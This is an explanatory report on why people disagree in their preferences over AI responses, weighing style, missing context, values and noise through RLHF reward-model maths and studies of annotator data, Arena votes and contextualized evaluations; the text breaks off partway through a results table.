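# Do users' differing preferences over AI responses reflect style, context or values?

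## What it means for users to disagree about an AI response

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from human judgements of their answers. People see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the one they like better, and developers train the assistant to produce responses like the ones people pick. But people often disagree, and two readers can make opposite choices without either being mistaken. One may like short answers, they may imagine different situations behind the prompt or disagree about what is right, or one may have clicked without much thought. The reason matters because the remedies differ. A length setting would satisfy people who differ in taste, and a follow-up question would help where facts are missing, but neither would resolve a moral disagreement.

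### From a choice to a reward model

Each preference pair in the data consists of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a record of which one a person preferred. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers prefer to generate the candidate responses with the model they are training or a closely related one. Some of the choices come from recruited annotators, who often work through specialist data vendors and judge responses to prompts that somebody else may have written. Others come from users judging responses to their own prompts, as when ChatGPT shows two answers side by side for the user to choose between. Many interfaces let people indicate how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie, but developers commonly discard that detail before training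 and keep only which response was preferred. The preferred response may still be incorrect, because the person only has to judge it better than the alternative.

Developers can't ask people about every response an assistant might give, so they train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, r, that predicts how well people will like the response. They then adjust the assistant until its responses score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Language models now supply many of the judgements in place of people, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

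The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e raised to the power r gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's is one point higher, and 95% when A's is three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected) across the dataset.

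Suppose a hundred people judge one pair of responses and seventy choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(70/30), about 0.85, because at that gap the formula returns exactly 70%. The calculation uses only the vote split, so the gap is the same whether all hundred lean mildly towards A and would each choose it seven times out of ten, or seventy would always choose A and thirty would always choose B for reasons they could explain. Because the score r does not depend on who is judging, each response has one score for everybody, and the thirty choices of B can appear only as chance.

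In the statistical theory behind the formula, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, each response has one underlying reward. The judge perceives that reward with a random error and picks whichever response seems better at that moment. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts from a more realistic model, in which each annotator has a separate utility and the error remains. The standard procedure still fits a single reward to everyone's pooled choices, so the error term absorbs differences between people along with slips of attention.

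Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed the effect of this pooling in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but never reaches the reward model. This is much broader than "context" as used here, because it includes who the annotator is and what mood they were in, as well as circumstances the prompt left out. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, but the students who need the grant lose a lot. More generally, the paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward, given unlimited data on randomly chosen comparisons, ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that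 a response beats the alternatives. If 80% of customers prefer the other content, information about the grant wins 20% of those comparisons, however much it is worth to the people who want it.

In principle, a reward model should give nearly equal scores to two responses that split annotators evenly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training reward models on two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair, then evaluating them on 500 held-out examples from each. When annotators favoured different responses, and the split went beyond ties and slight leanings, the models still scored one response well above the other, by margins similar to those on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not fix this. The models were small ones from 2024, so the exact margins are dated. But even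 if a reward model scored evenly split pairs correctly, the gap between its scores would be near zero both for two responses that divided the public evenly and for two equally dull ones.

### How much agreement is more than chance

Raw agreement rates flatter the data, since two people who toss coins between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

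If two people each pick A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. If they agree on 63% of pairs, κ = (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, which is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Agreement of about 63% also occurs in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's early work towards Claude, reports roughly that rate between the company's researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled its data. The researchers called it poor compared with similar projects. Later datasets show similar agreement. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, the two datasets in their experiment. Weighted κ counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two judgements are on the scale, so these figures are only roughly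 comparable with the 0.26.

Very different populations can produce the same low κ. In one hypothetical population, everybody prefers the same response in each pair but chooses it only 75.5% of the time. In another, everybody always chooses the response they prefer, but on each pair about a quarter of people prefer a different response from the rest. In both populations, two people drawn at random will agree on 63% of pairs (0.755² + 0.245²), so κ will be 0.26. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, make the general point that agreement measures do not distinguish ambiguity from unreliability. Asking the same people twice would separate the two populations, because people in the first would match their own earlier answers only 63% of the time, while people in the second always would.

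### Four sources, defined by what would remove the disagreement

That suggests we can define any source of disagreement by what would make the disagreement go away. An everyday prompt might be, "My mother is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. Should I move her into a care home?"

Style is how a response is written: its length, format, tone and reading level. Suppose both responses advise trying paid help at home first. One gives this advice in a numbered list with headings, while the other uses three gentle paragraphs and begins by acknowledging how hard the decision must be. One reader finds the list cold, and another finds the paragraphs padded. The two readers would have nothing to disagree about if both responses were written in the same style.

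Context means facts about the person or the request that change which response is useful. Suppose one response recommends a care home and the other recommends grab rails and a daily visit from a carer. The first reader's mother has dementia and leaves the gas on, while the second reader's mother is mentally sharp and has a son next door. The readers choose differently, but if the prompt described either mother's circumstances, both would choose the same response. Annotators are usually judging a prompt about someone else's mother, so they have to imagine the missing circumstances, and they can disagree because they imagine different ones.

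Suppose the prompt now states that the mother is of sound mind, that her doctor expects another fall within the year, and that she refuses to leave her house. Both responses are in the same plain prose. One advises the child to accept her refusal, and the other says that a child's duty to keep a parent safe justifies pressing her hard. Readers who accept these facts may still prefer different responses, because some put independence first and others safety or family duty. They disagree about values, meaning what a person holds to be good, right or important, so restyling the responses or adding detail will not end the disagreement.

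Noise is the variation that would appear even if the same person judged the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which is the rate expected if people have a settled preference but act on it only four times in five. The sample is very small, but it suggests that not every split between two people reflects a difference between them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, found by searching for repeated judgements in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. One annotator had rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a hundred-point scale.

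The weakness of defining values by elimination is that any disagreement the other tests miss is counted as one about values. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) summarises psychological research on why people with the same evidence choose differently. They may define the problem differently, give the same cues different weights, or hold different mental models of how the evidence came about. Two people who share all their values can still disagree about the mother because one believes that most care homes are negligent and the other believes that most are kind. Ghafouri and colleagues add that annotators may interpret the same word differently. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. So a disagreement that remains after the response is restyled, facts are added and users are asked again may still not be about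 values.

These categories do not match those in Xu and Jurgens's more general taxonomy, which sorts disagreement by where it enters the process. Data factors lie in the text itself, such as ambiguity or missing information. Task factors lie in the instructions, the rating scale, the interface and the order of presentation. Annotator factors include individual and group identity as well as inconsistency, which the survey, citing Abercrombie and colleagues, puts at around 25% of responses across four language tasks. Missing context is mainly a data factor, while tastes and values are annotator factors. The four-way scheme has no category for task factors, which can distort the results of its tests. For example, a person who habitually picks the response on the left will look perfectly consistent in a repeat test that keeps the same order. Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic variation,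 which a model could learn, from random variation, and acknowledge that the factors cannot always be cleanly separated in real settings.

### Hard cases

Technical level, hedging, neutrality on controversies and refusals can each be classified as style, context or values. Zhang and colleagues classify technical level as style, under the name "complexity", but they attribute differences over it to users' backgrounds and goals, which sounds like context. A reader who objects to being talked down to may also be objecting to a lack of respect. Hedging can be a verbal habit, a sensible response to a prompt that omits the facts, or a principled reluctance to tell people how to live. Neutrality is even harder to classify. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, one PRISM annotator scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because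 it can seem either balanced or evasive. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between people when native Arabic speakers rated responses for cultural appropriateness. On political and religious questions, some annotators credited a response for presenting several viewpoints, while others marked it down for not taking an Arab-Islamic position. In the same study, a model declined to write a Facebook post about the hijab and its harms. Two annotators gave the refusal the top score of 5 because it declined to attack the hijab, and a third gave it 1 for failing to do the task. The annotators rated single responses, but nothing suggests that they would agree if they chose between two responses instead. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by putting refusals in a separate class, whereas *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats even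 differences over tone and conciseness as expressions of plural human values. Two studies could therefore analyze the same choices and report different shares for style and for values.

### Three explanations, and a doubt about the data

One explanation of diverging preferences is that users differ mostly in the length, format and tone they like, and would largely agree about content if the style were equal. Another is that people in the same circumstances would mostly want the same response, but prompts leave those circumstances out. A third is that people disagree about what is good or right, so neither rewriting the response nor adding detail to the prompt would make them agree. Noise can be present in all three cases, and it inflates the observed disagreement.

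Existing data may not be enough to tell these explanations apart. The tests above need repeat judgements, restyled responses and prompts with the missing facts filled in, and ordinary preference datasets rarely contain even repeat judgements. A mathematical result by Qin and colleagues, reported in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), adds another obstacle: when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences behind them. For example, suppose three responses advise the worried son or daughter to keep the mother at home, try a short stay in a care home, or move her in for good, and each person judges only one pair. In one population, half the people rank the responses in that order and half in the reverse order, so the short stay is everyone's second choice. In another, half rank them short stay, home, permanent move, and half rank them permanent move, home,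 short stay, so staying at home is everyone's second choice. Both populations would split 50–50 on every pair, as would people choosing at random. Asking each person to rank all three responses would reveal the difference.

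## The case that users mostly disagree about style

If users disagree mostly about style, the pairs of responses that divide them should often have similar content but different presentation. To check this, Zhang and colleagues read the pairs that had divided annotators in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and classified the apparent causes. The published datasets had included only one combined judgement per pair, so Zhang and colleagues also released the individual judgements.

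### What divided the annotators

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, mostly to real users' requests to chatbots. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing the response they preferred or declaring a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored every response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, which fits with MultiPref's lower κ.

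The threshold is fairly low, since only one of the four annotators needs to have a strong preference. In a held-out sample of 500 MultiPref pairs, 178 diverged, but only 74 had at least one annotator who significantly preferred each response. Careless choices could also produce a rate like 39%. If four annotators shared every preference but each recorded the wrong choice 12% of the time, all four would choose correctly on 60% of the pairs (0.88⁴), and nearly all the other 40% would contain a disagreement. Dropping the pairs with only slight preferences removes some of these errors, but not those where an annotator marked the wrong response "significantly better".

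In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two people screened for expertise judged each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Chance could easily produce that result. If all four people had the same preference and each acted on it 75.5% of the time, as in one of the hypothetical populations described earlier, the groups would choose opposite winners on about 17% of such pairs. Another of Jha's results is harder to explain by indifference. The majority verdicts of experts and crowdworkers differed about as often when the two responses came from closely matched models (48%) as when one model was much better than the other (51%). If people disagreed mainly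 because the responses were equally good, they should have disagreed more often when the models were closely matched.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes into ten categories. Each percentage below is the share of a dataset's diverging pairs to which a category applied.

| Category | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
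| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headed sections comparing two Chinese hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
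| Refusal over capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal against another | Two ways of rejecting a claim that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two unsuitable algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. But one pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%, and adding the four style rows (verbosity, format, aesthetic taste and complexity) would not give the share of pairs that were about style. Style accounts for about half of all the labels in MultiPref and two thirds in HelpSteer2. If complexity is counted under context, where it arguably belongs, those shares fall to 45% and 60%, but style is still the largest class in both datasets. The paper's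 headline figure is that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or the reading of an underspecified prompt. This is weaker evidence about style than it seems, because it combines style with missing context.

These percentages come from small samples. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement. κ was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when two coders counted as agreeing only if they assigned exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's α, a similar measure that here gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62. So the coders agreed far better than the annotators had, but they still often differed over a pair's causes. Even with 100 pairs, a figure of 38% also has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way.

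A deeper problem is that the coders saw which responses had split the annotators but did not ask them why. The two answers about the necklace differ in content as well as length. The long one, which is seven times longer, lists things to consider, while the short one says it depends on the person's taste. Verbosity is the obvious guess for what split people, but somebody who chose the long answer may have wanted those considerations and been indifferent to its length. Rewriting the responses to change only their style would settle the matter, but this exercise did not include that step.

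### Why reward models still pick a winner

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were about as confident in their favoured response when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave its favoured response an average probability of 79% when annotators agreed, 80% when they diverged, and 82% when each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Training on every individual judgement instead lowered these figures to 67%, 66% and 69%, so confidence fell by a similar amount whether or not annotators agreed.

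Majority voting removes the split before training starts, because a three-to-one vote and a unanimous one are both recorded simply as a win. Individual judgements preserve the split, but a reward model also has to score pairs it has never seen, using whatever they have in common with the training pairs. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 65% of the time. The model learns to add points for length, so it gives a 356-word response and a 53-word one very different scores. The score doesn't record that length divides people more than, say, correctness does. Pairs that most annotators called ties did get smaller margins (58% with individual judgements), probably because the responses differed less in anything the model had learned to reward.

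A small gap between two responses' scores is therefore a poor sign that people will disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random pair people disagree about as more divisive than a random pair they agree about. Guessing gives 0.50. The score gap gave 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Larger public reward models of the time did no better than guessing. On MultiPref, Skywork (27 billion parameters) reached 0.49 and Nemotron (70 billion) reached 0.40.

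Their alternative was a reward model that predicts a range of opinion for each response, expressed as a mean and a variance. Training adjusts both until the predicted shares of annotators who call a response slightly better, significantly better or tied match the recorded shares. This raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the model predicted individual choices as accurately as before. A version that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Some of the disagreement can therefore be predicted from the text alone, which would not be possible if it were all due to carelessness. A high variance does not identify the cause, though, which could be a response's bullet points or its politics.

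Zhang and colleagues also used the score-predicting version to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts whose responses seemed most likely to receive both the lowest and the highest score. In 21 of them, some models had complied while others refused, and in another 8 the task was underspecified. They looked only for those two patterns, so style may explain the disagreement over many of the others. Even so, verbosity may be the most common cause of disagreement but not of the sharpest disagreements, which often concerned whether the assistant should help at all.

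Like reward models, LLM judges tend to pick a winner even when annotators disagree. With a standard judging prompt, the judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer relying on that judge would see a clear result and miss the disagreement.

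### Estimating tastes from Arena votes

Hand-coding can suggest that people disagree about tables or length, but it doesn't estimate how many people like each. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated this from votes on Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models chosen at random, and vote for one. Voters judge responses to their own prompts, so unlike annotators they know what they wanted. The data cover 128,317 English-language votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, on responses from 105 models. Voters declared a tie in 17% of these votes and rejected both answers in 15%.

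The researchers measured thirteen style features of every response: length, ordered lists, unordered lists, headers, bold text, tables, emoji, links, reading ease, positive tone, negative tone, assertive hedging and tentative hedging. The language model GLM 5.2 scored each response's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample and put an estimated 81% of responses in the same band (low, middle or high) as GLM 5.2 had.

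They then fitted a choice model, in which a user's liking for a response is a sum:

liking = style features × the user's tastes + model attributes × the user's tastes + general appeal of the model − cost of inaccuracy × the user's accuracy weight + chance

If a user does not reject both answers, the probability of choosing A over B depends on how much more the user likes A than B. The formula is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but this gap now varies from user to user. Tastes for style follow a bell curve, where the mean is the average user's taste and the standard deviation measures how much users differ. Because the sum includes the accuracy score, the style tastes describe how people would choose between equally accurate answers.

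Most of the data show only one choice by each voter, so the researchers estimated the bell curves without observing any individual's tastes. As a rough example of how that can work, suppose accuracy predicts the winner well when neither response has a table, but much less well when only one does. Some people may strongly like tables and others strongly dislike them, and these preferences may sometimes outweigh accuracy. In the estimation, the extra unpredictability leads to a wide estimated spread in taste for tables. When Fradkin and colleagues simulated votes from their own model and estimated the tastes again from those votes, they recovered the larger spreads to within 5%, but not the smallest ones. This check shows that the method works if the choice model is right, but it doesn't test that assumption.

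Accuracy mattered most on average. A user with average tastes would choose a response scored 7 for accuracy over an otherwise identical one scored 3 about 73% of the time, and a response one standard deviation longer than its rival about 60% of the time. Users also varied in how much they cared about accuracy. By the model's estimate, 16% gave it no weight.

### From a spread of tastes to a share of disagreement

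With a mean and a spread, we can work out how many people have the opposite taste from the average user. It is the part of the bell curve that lies on the other side of zero:

share with the opposite taste = Φ(−|mean| / spread)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that falls below a given point. For tables, the mean is 0.16 and the spread 0.78. A mean of 0.16 is a mild liking, enough for a response with a table to beat an otherwise identical one 54% of the time. But zero is only 0.16 / 0.78, or 0.21, standard deviations below the mean, and 42% of the curve lies beyond it. So 42% of users would prefer the response without the table. For emoji, the mean is 0.10 and the spread 0.99, so 46% dislike them. Length is different, because its mean of 0.39 is larger than its spread of 0.30, and only about 9% of users prefer shorter responses.

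The share with the opposite taste is a poor guide to how much disagreement a feature causes, because people can disagree about links only when one response has them. A better measure takes account of how often, and how much, two responses differ. If a user's taste for a feature is above average by some amount v, and response A has d more of the feature than response B, the user's gap in liking shifts by v × d towards A. Over all users and pairs, the variance of that shift is

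contribution to disagreement = spread² × variance of the difference between two responses

If we treat the two responses as independent, the variance of their difference is twice the variance of one response. Emoji appear in 11% of responses, which gives a variance of 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.098. Doubling that and multiplying by 0.99² gives emoji a contribution of 0.19. Fradkin and colleagues rescaled length to a variance of 1, so its contribution is 2 × 0.30², or 0.18.

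| Feature | Mean taste | Spread | Opposite taste | How common | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% | 11% of responses | 0.19 |
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% | varies in every pair | 0.18 |
| Links | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% | 4% of responses | 0.17 |
| Tables | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% | 6% of responses | 0.07 |

Length contributes almost as much to the disagreement as emoji. Few people prefer short answers, but users differ in how strongly they prefer long ones. One user may choose a longer answer despite a factual error, while another chooses the shorter one because it is correct. Treating the two responses as independent probably overstates length's contribution, because a request for an essay makes both answers long. Links contribute a lot despite being rare, and tables contribute less than half as much as emoji, length or links.

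The same calculation for all thirteen style features gives a total of about 1.0. The choice model also assumes that chance adds π²/3, or about 3.3, to the variance of the gap between two responses. In this model, then, differences in style taste affect people's choices much less than everything it treats as chance. Users' differing concern for accuracy contributes roughly 0.8 on the same calculation, more than any single style feature, though that figure is probably also too high because a hard prompt tends to produce two inaccurate answers. Letting tastes vary also improves predictions only slightly. The full model raised the probability of a typical held-out vote by about 1.6% over a simpler model that used the same style features and accuracy scores but gave everybody the same tastes, and part of that gain came from other refinements.

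### What knowing a user's tastes would be worth

Small contributions could still matter to a platform that has many responses to choose from. Fradkin and colleagues collected answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena prompts and compared ways of choosing which answer to serve. The baseline always served the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. A router (a program that picks among the answers) beat the baseline 54% of the time when it chose based on the prompt and average tastes. It won 65% of the time when it used the prompt and each user's own tastes. For 53% of users, the best single model was not Gemini 2.5 Pro.

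Some of that benefit remained when both routers chose among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of answers from ten models. The router that used information about the user's tastes won 61% of the time, and the other won 56%. A single model's answers to the same prompt vary enough for a user's tastes to matter.

A platform could also tell a single model what each user likes. The researchers wrote up to four plain instructions for each of 100 users based on their strongest style tastes, such as to keep the answer short or avoid emoji. Gemini's answers with these instructions beat its ordinary answers 68% of the time when judged by the intended user's tastes, but only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's. Nearly all the improvement came from links, emoji, tables and length. Links accounted for 42% of it, although the choice model gives a link the same value whether or not it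 works. Combining the instructions with routing raised the win rate against the baseline to 77%.

Fradkin and colleagues simulated these users by drawing tastes from the estimated bell curves, then used the same choice model to predict which answers they would prefer. If the model overestimates how much tastes differ, it also overestimates the benefit of catering to those differences. The simulation also assumes that a user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next, although the Arena data cannot distinguish lasting tastes from temporary ones. The AI models studied are from 2025 or earlier, and Fradkin and colleagues put more weight on the method than on the exact gains.

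Ratings from real people suggest a more modest role for style. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, in which 1,396 participants rated answers from 21 models in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the hundred-point scale, with the model and other features held constant. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and language typical of refusals with scores 2.1 points lower.

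Participants also differed in how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues searched their written comments for requests for longer or shorter answers. The search found requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, though it missed most of the indirect requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The estimated reward for an extra standard deviation of length would be about 3.5 points lower for someone who had asked for shorter answers in every earlier conversation than for someone who had done so in none. This is better evidence of a personal taste in style than an overall pattern of votes, because it connects what a person asked for with what the same person later rewarded.

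But information about a person hardly helped to predict their choices. The most useful kind raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general raised it by 1.11. Participants typically had six conversations, which is too few to estimate anyone's tastes well. In the Arena simulation, observing 40 choices per user closed 58% of the gap between the router based on average tastes and the one based on each user's own. Users' tastes may be real but slow to learn, or they may be weaker or less stable than the simulated ones. The two results fit both explanations equally well.

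### Disagreements that would look like style

Both main studies measure style in detail but have little or no way to record values. In the taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues, only the refusal categories have an obvious place for a moral conflict. The example about disciplining a pet is probably a disagreement over how people should treat animals, but the coders classed it as a refusal over safety. If users disagreed over two essays that both complied with the request but took opposite sides on immigration, a coder would have to attribute the disagreement to style, an underspecified task or an error. Value conflicts are therefore rare in this scheme partly because of its categories.

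The Arena choice model has a similar gap. It includes thirteen style features and an accuracy score, but no measure of the position a response takes. If two answers about abortion have the same length, format and accuracy but reach opposite conclusions, the model can distinguish them only by which system wrote them, so a moral split among voters goes into the chance term. If certain systems refuse more often or lean towards one side, the split may instead appear as a preference for those systems. Some of it could also be mistaken for a style preference, since a reader who wants a firm moral verdict might seem to prefer assertive language.

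Users' tastes for model attributes are large enough to make this possible. The best single model differed from the average user's best for 27% of simulated users when the simulation included only style tastes, and for 47% when it included only tastes for model attributes. The tastes for model attributes are almost entirely for two of them, whether the model reasons at length before answering and how much text it can take in at once. Arena voters did not know which models they were judging, so a liking for models that can take in more text must reflect something else about their answers. It could be a style feature that nobody measured, better handling of long requests, or a difference in what the models are willing to say.

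Missing context could also look like a difference in style. A table is useful for comparing phone contracts but jarring in a letter of condolence. The choice model lets the value of a table depend on the request, but it summarises each request in only three numbers. If those numbers don't capture the difference between two such requests, votes about tables will look erratic, and this variation will show up in the estimates as differences in users' tastes. The same goes for links, which can be useful, irrelevant or broken. Some of the estimated spread may therefore reflect whether a feature suited the occasion, and two users with the same taste could appear to disagree.

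Even length is not purely a matter of style. Chen and colleagues found that participants thought longer answers were more factual and covered more viewpoints. Length itself may have created that impression, or the longer answers may actually have contained more. If they did contain more, users who seem to prefer length actually prefer content, and padding a short answer would not satisfy them.

When people are asked directly about style, how much they liked an answer can affect how they describe it. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers hold 314 text conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, half about an emotional experience and half about an encyclopaedia topic. Afterwards, the workers rated how much they had liked the conversation and how closely the system's style had matched their own. The correlation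 between the two ratings was 0.75 in the emotional conversations and 0.67 in the factual ones.

Outsiders, however, did not see the same style matches as the users. Three other people read each of 96 conversations and rated how similar the styles were. Their average ratings had a correlation of −0.28 with the users' own in the emotional conversations and 0.01 in the factual ones. One user, who described a surprise birthday party and got enthusiastic replies, gave the style match the top score of 5, while the three outsiders gave it 2, 2 and 4. Perhaps users notice a resemblance that a reader cannot. But users who reported a close match in the emotional conversations also tended to find the system empathetic (a correlation of 0.66), as one would expect if a good conversation raised all their ratings. The outsiders are a weak check, since they agreed little among themselves, with α below 0.25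 on every question. Still, liking an answer may lead users to report a matching style, rather than the reverse.

### How much disagreement taste alone can produce

These objections show that conflicts over values or circumstances could be hidden in the evidence for style, but low agreement alone does not show that they are there. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated from written descriptions. On average, two participants agreed on only 62.4% of pairs, and κ was 0.25, almost the same as for the early Anthropic data and for MultiPref, even though moral values are hardly at stake in the design of a media player or a login page.

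Participants could explain many of their disagreements. In Peng and colleagues' study, thirteen participants wrote down their reasons for their choices on the 106 pairs that had divided people ten to ten or eleven to nine. Four considerations recurred, which were the amount of imagery, readability against visual polish, simplicity against completeness, and light against dark colours. Sometimes people wanted opposite things, such as a dark theme or a light one. At other times they weighed the same things differently, with one person caring more about readability and another about polish. This second kind of disagreement resembles the one over length on Arena, where most users lean the same way but to different degrees.

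Noise does not seem to explain all of the disagreement. When Peng and colleagues randomly split the prompts into two halves, people who stressed readability over polish in one half tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.84 for simplicity against completeness, 0.68 for imagery and 0.53 for colour, and fewer people had mentioned the last two often enough to be included. Participants also kept 92.7% of their original choices when explaining them, but they could see those choices, so this is little evidence of whether they would have chosen the same way afresh.

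The study tested screens rather than prose, and people may have stronger tastes in colour and layout than in paragraphs. It also offered no option for a tie, so people with no real preference had to pick a side, which lowers agreement. Agreement reached 72% on forms, which leave less room for taste because they have a clear purpose and a conventional layout, but only 54% to 57% on media players, cameras, login pages and pages of terms.

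## The case that missing context produces the disagreement

In the study of app screens, participants agreed most about forms, which have an obvious purpose, but the purpose of many prompts is unclear. Someone who types "Is coffee good for you?" may be a student before an exam or someone with high blood pressure, and a cheerful answer about antioxidants and alertness suits the student far better. As with the prompt about the 84-year-old mother, annotators who imagine different people may choose different responses, and the disagreement will look like one of taste or values.

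If missing context produces the disagreement, people should mostly agree once they know who is asking and why. Zhang and colleagues hand-coded pairs of responses on which people's preferences diverged, and traced only about a fifth of them to an underspecified task. This is modest support for the explanation, but coders can easily overlook a circumstance that nobody wrote down. A better test is to supply the missing facts and see whether agreement rises.

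### Supplying the missing facts

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, ran this test on 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare language models. They had GPT-4o label what each query left open, with several labels allowed per query. It labelled 76% open-ended (many detailed answers would do), 19% subjective, such as a request to name the greatest philosopher of the twentieth century, and 18% lacking essential information, such as "What is the best team in the league?" The 76% overstates how often missing context matters, because a request to explain how something works counts as open-ended even if one good explanation would satisfy nearly everybody. On a stricter test, three language models all labelled 1,881 of the queries (53%) as needing more context.

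For those queries, the models wrote follow-up questions with sets of possible answers. The question about coffee might lead to "Do you have hypertension?", with the answer "Yes". The researchers kept only the questions that all three models rated important, about nine per query. Human annotators rated 76% of a sample of the questions important. GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of answers, one per question, to create an invented user with about nine known facts or wishes.

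Annotators compared pairs of responses in three settings. In the first, the annotators and the models that wrote the responses were given only the query. In the second, the annotators were also given extra context. In the third, both the annotators and the models were given it. In each setting, three annotators judged responses from three pairs of models to each of 100 queries, which gave 2,700 ratings in total. The table shows the average share of the three annotators who chose the most popular option.

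| Models compared | No context | Annotators had context | Annotators and models had context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

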